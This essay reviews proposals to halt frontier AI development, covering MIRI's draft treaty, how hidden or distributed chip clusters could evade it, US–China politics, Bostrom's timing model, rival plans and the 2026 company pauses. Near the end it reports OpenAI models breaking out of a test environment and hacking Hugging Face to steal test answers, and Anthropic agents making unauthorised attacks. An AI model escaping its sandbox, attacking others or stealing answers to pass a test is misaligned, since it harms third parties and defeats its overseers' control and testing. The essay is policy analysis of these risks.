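Two years is long enough to make cheating on a new model impractical, but an unregistered cluster could reach the limit for further training in just over ten weeks. This gap matters because that limit is supposed to stop people from making large improvements to older models, and many powerful ones are freely available to download. Scher and colleagues say the registration threshold may have to come down to eight chips, but that would only double the time.

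A secret data centre could go much faster. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find clusters of about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those under 100 to be quite difficult to find. A hidden cluster of 1,000 could pass the limit for new models in twelve days. Scher and colleagues deliberately set that limit below the level they consider dangerous with 2025 algorithms, so passing it wouldn't be a disaster in itself. In four months, the same cluster could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations, which would only match the scale of models that companies had already released.

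Cheats could also divide the work among many small sites. Twenty-four groups of sixteen chips could in principle do in a month what one group would do in two years, though slow connections between the groups would reduce the gain. The draft counts chips that work together as a single cluster, wherever they are, and restricts research on methods for training across sites. Governments would still have to rely on sales records, intelligence and informants to detect this illegal training. Members would protect informants and offer them asylum.

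All these figures assume that algorithms don't improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the registration threshold would have to fall from sixteen H100s to about five after one year and to less than one after three. After four years it would be about a fifth of an H100, which is within the range of ordinary home computers. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is estimated to have cut the computation needed by a factor of seven on its own.

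MIRI's answer is to restrict research, which Scher and colleagues say they regret but consider unavoidable. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. But millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI, and Scher and colleagues concede that a few of them could work on a new approach with ordinary computers. Chip controls would therefore delay AGI development, but the length of the delay would depend on a research ban that is far harder to verify.

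AI can now do some of this research itself, which creates a problem the draft only partly covers. The draft lets people keep running existing models because, as of August 2025, those models didn't obviously seem capable of substantially advancing the creation of superintelligence. By January 2026, Amodei was writing that AI already substantially accelerated Anthropic's work on its next systems. In Chen and colleagues' experiment that August, Claude agents outperformed human researchers on several alignment problems. Scher and colleagues had warned that once AI could do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. They expected this to be more invasive and thought verification might eventually become impossible. A treaty signed now would need stricter rules on the use of existing models than the draft contains.

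### Cheating, leaving and the power of the enforcers

Under the draft, the United States and China could enforce the halt strongly against other countries but only weakly against each other. Inspecting a suspicious site requires consensus on the Executive Council, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues expect both to rely on their own intelligence services as well, and blocking an inspection would look suspicious. But if one country suspected the other of cheating, it would have few options that it doesn't already have. Amodei's complaint about enforcement is therefore strongest for the two countries whose compliance matters most.

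A member could also leave. North Korea withdrew from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and later tested a bomb, and sanctions didn't make it give up its programme. MIRI's draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing country would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. A country determined to race could refuse, and it would already have the chips. Scher and colleagues admit that destroying all AI chips would be safer in this respect, since a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild the industry. They decided against it so that people could keep the benefits of existing AI. They also mention a stronger safeguard, in which the United States and China could each permanently shut off the other's chips.

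Other countries have a different reason to worry, because the two founding powers could amend the treaty without anyone else's consent. Under the draft, any unauthorised training above the limits also counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a country that trained a model half the size of DeepSeek-V3 could in principle face a military strike. The attacker would have to show that force was necessary and proportionate, and the Council would review the strike afterwards. But if the attacker were the United States or China, it could use its veto to protect itself.

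Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the monitoring, but they think the present course carries a much greater risk of tyranny. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, they argue, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They also point out that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict the publication of nuclear research. Their comparison of the two risks is persuasive if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away, people would live under the new powers long before the danger those powers were meant to prevent could arise. A larger Council and an independent review of military action would reduce the risk of abuse, though both would make quick decisions harder.

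### Would China agree?

The common objection that China would overtake the United States is a strong one against a unilateral halt, but few campaigners propose that. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* makes fun of the confusion in a dialogue where one speaker keeps offering a mutual pause and the other keeps attacking a unilateral one. It quotes Yudkowsky, who wants enough major powers to stop together that none falls behind, and the campaign group PauseAI, which says that China must sign. Amodei's doubt that anyone could convince authoritarian governments to stop applies to these proposals, unlike his point about the democracies stopping alone.

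Stewart doesn't appear to have said publicly whether he thinks China would join a halt, but MIRI has argued that it might. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a MIRI memo last updated on 13 October, collects statements by Chinese officials and scientists. In July 2026, Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control" and for a global framework based on consensus. In September, China's main standards body for AI and cybersecurity warned that AI was showing signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, and that this might outpace human control. In 2023, Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, said that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", and Yi Zeng, a prominent Chinese scientist, signed the open letter calling for a pause.

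These statements make it hard to argue that Beijing sees AI risk as a Western obsession. But the officials are asking for governance and human control, and none proposes halting frontier development. Even Zhang's stop button would be kept ready for an emergency, which makes it closer to MIRI's off switch than to its treaty.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, is more sceptical about China's motives. It found that Chinese leaders had signalled concern about AI safety, but that their immediate priority was to promote AI for economic growth. MIRI counts China's new AI safety institute among the promising signs, whereas Carnegie thinks the government probably backs the institute mainly to take part in international discussions. Both could be right, since a government that wants a place in those discussions may be willing to negotiate. It is much less clear that it would give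 up growth or keep to an agreement that became expensive.

Under MIRI's draft treaty, members could normally sell AI chips to one another, so China could buy chips that American export controls now restrict. In exchange, it would have to admit American inspectors to its data centres and accept restrictions on research into better chips while it is still building its own chip industry. The United States would give up its lead in AI, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. It would also supply its main rival with chips that could be used for training if the treaty collapsed. This is the treaty's sharpest conflict with Amodei's plan, which depends on keeping those chips out of China.

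The United States may be as hard to persuade as China. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to impose centralised control of AI, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The technical body MIRI proposes would come close to imposing such control, even with an American veto. China prefers to give the UN a central role, but MIRI's draft puts two countries in charge.

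The two governments have at least begun to talk. AI Safety in China reports that before a summit in 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, seemed open to a wider agenda, saying both sides should "check brakes before setting off". Scher and colleagues had suggested starting with similarly modest steps, such as a promise not to be the first to launch AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then moving on to advance notice of large training runs and joint tests of inspection methods. The talks could lead in that direction, but both countries could also pursue the aim Bessent described while racing each other.

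## Lost benefits and the rival plans for slowing AI

Even a halt that every country obeyed would delay any benefits of superintelligence. If superintelligence could cure most diseases, people would die every year who might have lived, and everyone else would wait longer for the wealth it might create. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) gives a careful version of this objection in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that everyone also dies if nobody builds it, and that about 170,000 people already die each day. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who might die during a dangerous operation but will probably die of the disease without it.

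### How long is it worth waiting?

Bostrom's simplest calculation compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would cut everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 years of life. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, life expectancy after a launch is (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as x is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, x would have to be below 33%. Bostrom adds that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain and the least time to wait, so a policy that favours the worst-off should move faster.

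But Stewart says there are paths between never building superintelligence and building it as fast as possible, and MIRI doesn't want the halt to be permanent. The real choice is about how long to wait, and Bostrom models that too. Suppose the risk starts at p₀ and safety research reduces it by the same proportion each year. The best time to launch is then

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

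where r is the rate at which the risk falls, m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best wait is 9.4 years if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. If it starts at 5%, the best choice is to launch at once.

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent. That is a fair description of what the paper implies when the risk is low. But Stewart puts the risk with current methods at over 90%, and with an initial risk (p₀) of 90% and the same rate of safety progress, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about fifteen years. Stewart and Bostrom would still disagree about when to stop waiting. Under the formula, the launch should go ahead after those fifteen years, when the remaining risk would be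 about 19%. MIRI wants the halt to last until researchers have good reason to be confident that there is no catastrophic risk.

The formula also overstates the harm of a short delay. Its annual death rate of 1 in 40 would mean about 205 million deaths a year, while the actual 170,000 a day comes to 62 million. The model spreads deaths evenly over time, although most people alive today are not about to die. With the actual death rate, the fifteen-year wait becomes roughly twenty-five years. On Bostrom's assumptions, the right answer is between the two, because today's population will die faster as it ages.

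A more basic problem is that the arithmetic counts survivors' extra years as compensation for other people's deaths. It would justify a plan certain to kill 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom does consider people who value each extra year less the more years they have, and for them the best wait is somewhat longer. He also leaves future generations out of the paper and says the paper doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

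Counting future generations can reverse the result. The table gives an illustrative calculation for a ten-year halt. At today's rate, about 620 million of the world's 8.2 billion people would die of ordinary causes during the halt. Suppose a successful launch would prevent all such deaths, which favors Bostrom's side, and a failed one would kill everybody. If the risk of failure is p now and q after the halt, launching now leads to 8.2p billion deaths on average, and waiting leads to 0.62 + 7.58q billion. The right-hand column also counts 100 billion future people who will live only if humanity survives.

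| Risk if launched now | Risk after the halt must be below (people alive today) | Risk after the halt must be below (with future people) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | No reduction is enough | 4.5% |
| 10% | 2.6% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 45.9% | 49.7% |
| 90% | 89.2% | 89.9% |

At Stewart's 90%, the halt would save more present lives than it loses if it reduced the risk by even one percentage point. At 5%, the median answer in the survey he worked on, a ten-year halt would lose more present lives than it saves even if it removed the danger entirely. Over thirty years, which was Yudkowsky's guess in TIME, nearly 1.9 billion people would die at today's death rate, so the risk now would have to be above 23% for the halt to save more than that. People who put the risk lower can still support a long halt, but they have to count future generations or give some other reason why extinction is worse than the deaths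 it involves.

### Medicine and growth during a halt

Under MIRI's proposal, people would keep the AI they already have, and MIRI expects specialised systems to go on helping with biology and medicine. If those systems reduced death rates, fewer people would die while waiting for superintelligence. Bostrom agrees, and writes that if people became confident of a 90% fall in the rate of age-related decline within five years, it might make sense to put off superintelligence for fifty years. But he doubts that AI short of superintelligence will reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments must go through long trials and then reach billions of people. Nobody can yet estimate how much specialised AI would reduce the harm from a halt.

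Lost growth is a weaker objection than lost lives because a country can grow later. The objection becomes much stronger if the halt never ends. Bostrom thinks that a tightly enforced international ban is especially likely to become permanent, because development couldn't continue anywhere. The people in charge might be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and so might their successors. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, say that reaching the necessary confidence could take decades of research. MIRI's condition for ending the halt is sensible, but it leaves officials a lot of room to keep extending it.

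### MIRI's four paths

Barnett and Scher, who work on MIRI's governance team, describe four ways the world could respond to advanced AI. They rate each for the risk of misuse, war, losing control of AI, and a lasting bad outcome such as a global dictatorship.

MIRI's preferred path is to build an off switch and then, most likely, use it to halt frontier development. It rates three of the risks as low on this path and the risk of dictatorship as medium. MIRI says an AI disaster could prompt governments to use the switch, but governments shouldn't count on getting a warning. Building the switch could take years.

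On another path, the American government races to build superintelligence first and uses it to control AI worldwide. Barnett and Scher base this scenario partly on Amodei's writing, and rate every risk except misuse as high. Rivals might attack to stop the project. MIRI also thinks winning would not help, because without better alignment the AI systems would end up with the power.

Under the light-touch path, governments leave most decisions to the companies, as MIRI thought they were still doing in April 2026. This path carries a high risk of both loss of control and misuse. Companies would release powerful models openly, and MIRI doesn't expect defensive technology to keep up, since biological weapons are easier to make than to defend against.

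On the last path, countries would keep AI weak by sabotaging each other's projects or threatening to do so. Barnett and Scher see a medium risk of losing control and a high risk of war. This path also requires AI projects to have security strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough for rival governments to see what is happening and interfere.

MIRI accepts only the off switch and halt because it thinks that building superintelligence soon would likely lead to loss of control, and that no other path reliably prevents this. Someone who shares this view will probably reach the same conclusion. The comparison is less fair on the risk of war, because MIRI's low rating for the halt assumes that countries cooperate, while its own draft treaty provides for air strikes when they don't. Barnett and Scher list difficulty as a drawback of the halt, but the ratings don't show how dangerous a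 failed attempt would be.

### The rival plans

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published a plan in July 2026 that doesn't quite match any of the four paths. In its scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing, but an agreement between the United States and China delays it by ten years. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), companies in several countries would keep building stronger models, but slowly, and would share everything about them except the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Outsiders could then check the companies' safety work.

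Plan A would give up far fewer of AI's benefits than MIRI's halt. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that under Plan A the economy would still roughly double every year, and that only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by a member of the team, argues that countries should keep adding compute under such an agreement, as long as they prepare to control that compute if the agreement breaks down. It also argues that the amount of safety work done during a slowdown matters more than the slowdown's length.

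Stewart's argument about the two thresholds is the main reason to prefer a halt over Plan A. If AI can cause a catastrophe before it can solve alignment, slow progress still leads to the catastrophe. Plan A's inspectors would also have a harder job than MIRI's, because they would have to judge which new systems are safe, while MIRI's could mostly count chips and computing operations. But researchers can learn things from stronger models that they can't learn from today's, and Bostrom expects the fastest safety progress just after AGI exists. He would move quickly to that point and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. This plan works only if developers can safely contain the system while they study it.

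Other campaigners are closer to MIRI's position. The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. The statement is much shorter than MIRI's proposed treaty and does not specify how the ban would be enforced, which makes it easier to sign. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes that countries first pass their own restrictions and then create international institutions by treaty, to prevent superintelligence for twenty years.

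In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. Reason reported that it would ban superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. An American law can create inspectors and penalties without waiting for China to agree. But Scher and colleagues' estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months applies to this bill, as it does to any American pause.

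More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a milder statement, "Pacing the Frontier", that July. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools to slow AI down, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Amodei signed it. Six months earlier, he had called stopping or substantially slowing AI untenable. By signing, he asked for much the same preparations as MIRI wants for its off switch, though he didn't commit himself to a halt.

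Soares welcomed the statement but thought it far too soft. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi quotes him as saying that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, somebody would close it immediately. Soares wanted the signatories to say that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research gets out of control. Zvi, who supports the statement, agreed with that wording but thought many signatories would not have signed a statement that included the word "stop". Duleba described this choice between a stronger message and broader support in 2024, and here the softer message did win over people whom MIRI had not.

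Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan reject the choice between stopping AI and carrying on as before. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they argue that AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the technology improves. They want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient. Willison (2026) quotes a related argument from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who thinks the best reason to keep training smarter models quickly is to build defences against other AI. He adds that this must not become an excuse for recklessness.

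An incident at OpenAI that summer gives some support to both sides. Two of the company's models broke out of a closed test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. One of them was an unreleased research model, so slow public adoption would not have protected against it. But Nolan reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the attack on its own, days before OpenAI linked the attack to its models. Resilience worked in this case, but MIRI is concerned about systems that no defender could contain.

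| Plan | What it would stop | What triggers it | Who enforces it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's halt | Large training runs and research that advances general AI | A treaty led by the United States and China | Both governments, with inspectors and sanctions | When developers can proceed safely |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Development of superintelligence | Nothing further; the ban should start now | Left open | When scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |
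| *A Narrow Path* | Superintelligence and dangerous steps towards it | National laws, then a treaty | National regulators, then international bodies | After about twenty years |
| Plan A | Runaway AI self-improvement | A deal between the United States and China | Both governments, with outside checks on companies | Superintelligence arrives in 2040 |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nothing yet | A later decision to slow down | Left open | Left open |
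| Sanders and Casar's bill | Superintelligence and its precursors in the United States | Congress passes it | The federal government | Congress could repeal it |
| Resilience and reform | No general stop | Work starts now | Existing and reformed institutions | No end date |

### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. Altman said it had forced the company to pause training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). On 18 August, OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, on its latest models for two weeks while it improved its safeguards. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives a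 further reason: early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the company's "critical" level of hacking ability.

Nolan (2026) reported on 2 September that Anthropic had also paused some training after its own agents carried out unauthorised attacks. A week later, Fortune (2026) reported that both companies were nonetheless said to be working on more powerful models.

OpenAI described its two-week pause as part of a temporary slowdown in scaling up its models. The technology site TechSpot noted that the company never said when the slowdown started or when it planned to return to a normal pace. Altman warned that the new safeguards need a good deal of compute. The monitoring alone is estimated to use roughly 20% as much compute as running the monitored models.

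The pauses support part of what Stewart says, because OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped valuable training runs that summer while competing hard. The pauses also partly answer his question about what evidence would make a company stop, since OpenAI stopped after its models attacked another company. But OpenAI resumed once it had better safeguards against that kind of incident, whereas Stewart wants companies to wait for a solution to alignment.

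The pauses didn't fully test his claim that an international halt is possible. Each company made its own decision, could reverse it, and didn't have to prove to a rival or a foreign government that it had stopped. Bostrom quite likes pauses of this kind, in which a leading company gives up some of its lead, because they need no new authority and end when a competitor catches up. They would also be short, since by his estimate at the start of 2026 the leader was only a few months ahead.

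Stewart does not appear to have responded publicly to the pauses. A two-week pause at one company gains little time if its rivals continue, but that is a reason to want an agreement rather than to dismiss slowing down. Such a pause also can't show how much time a joint halt would gain, because that would depend on how well governments could find secret training and restrict research.
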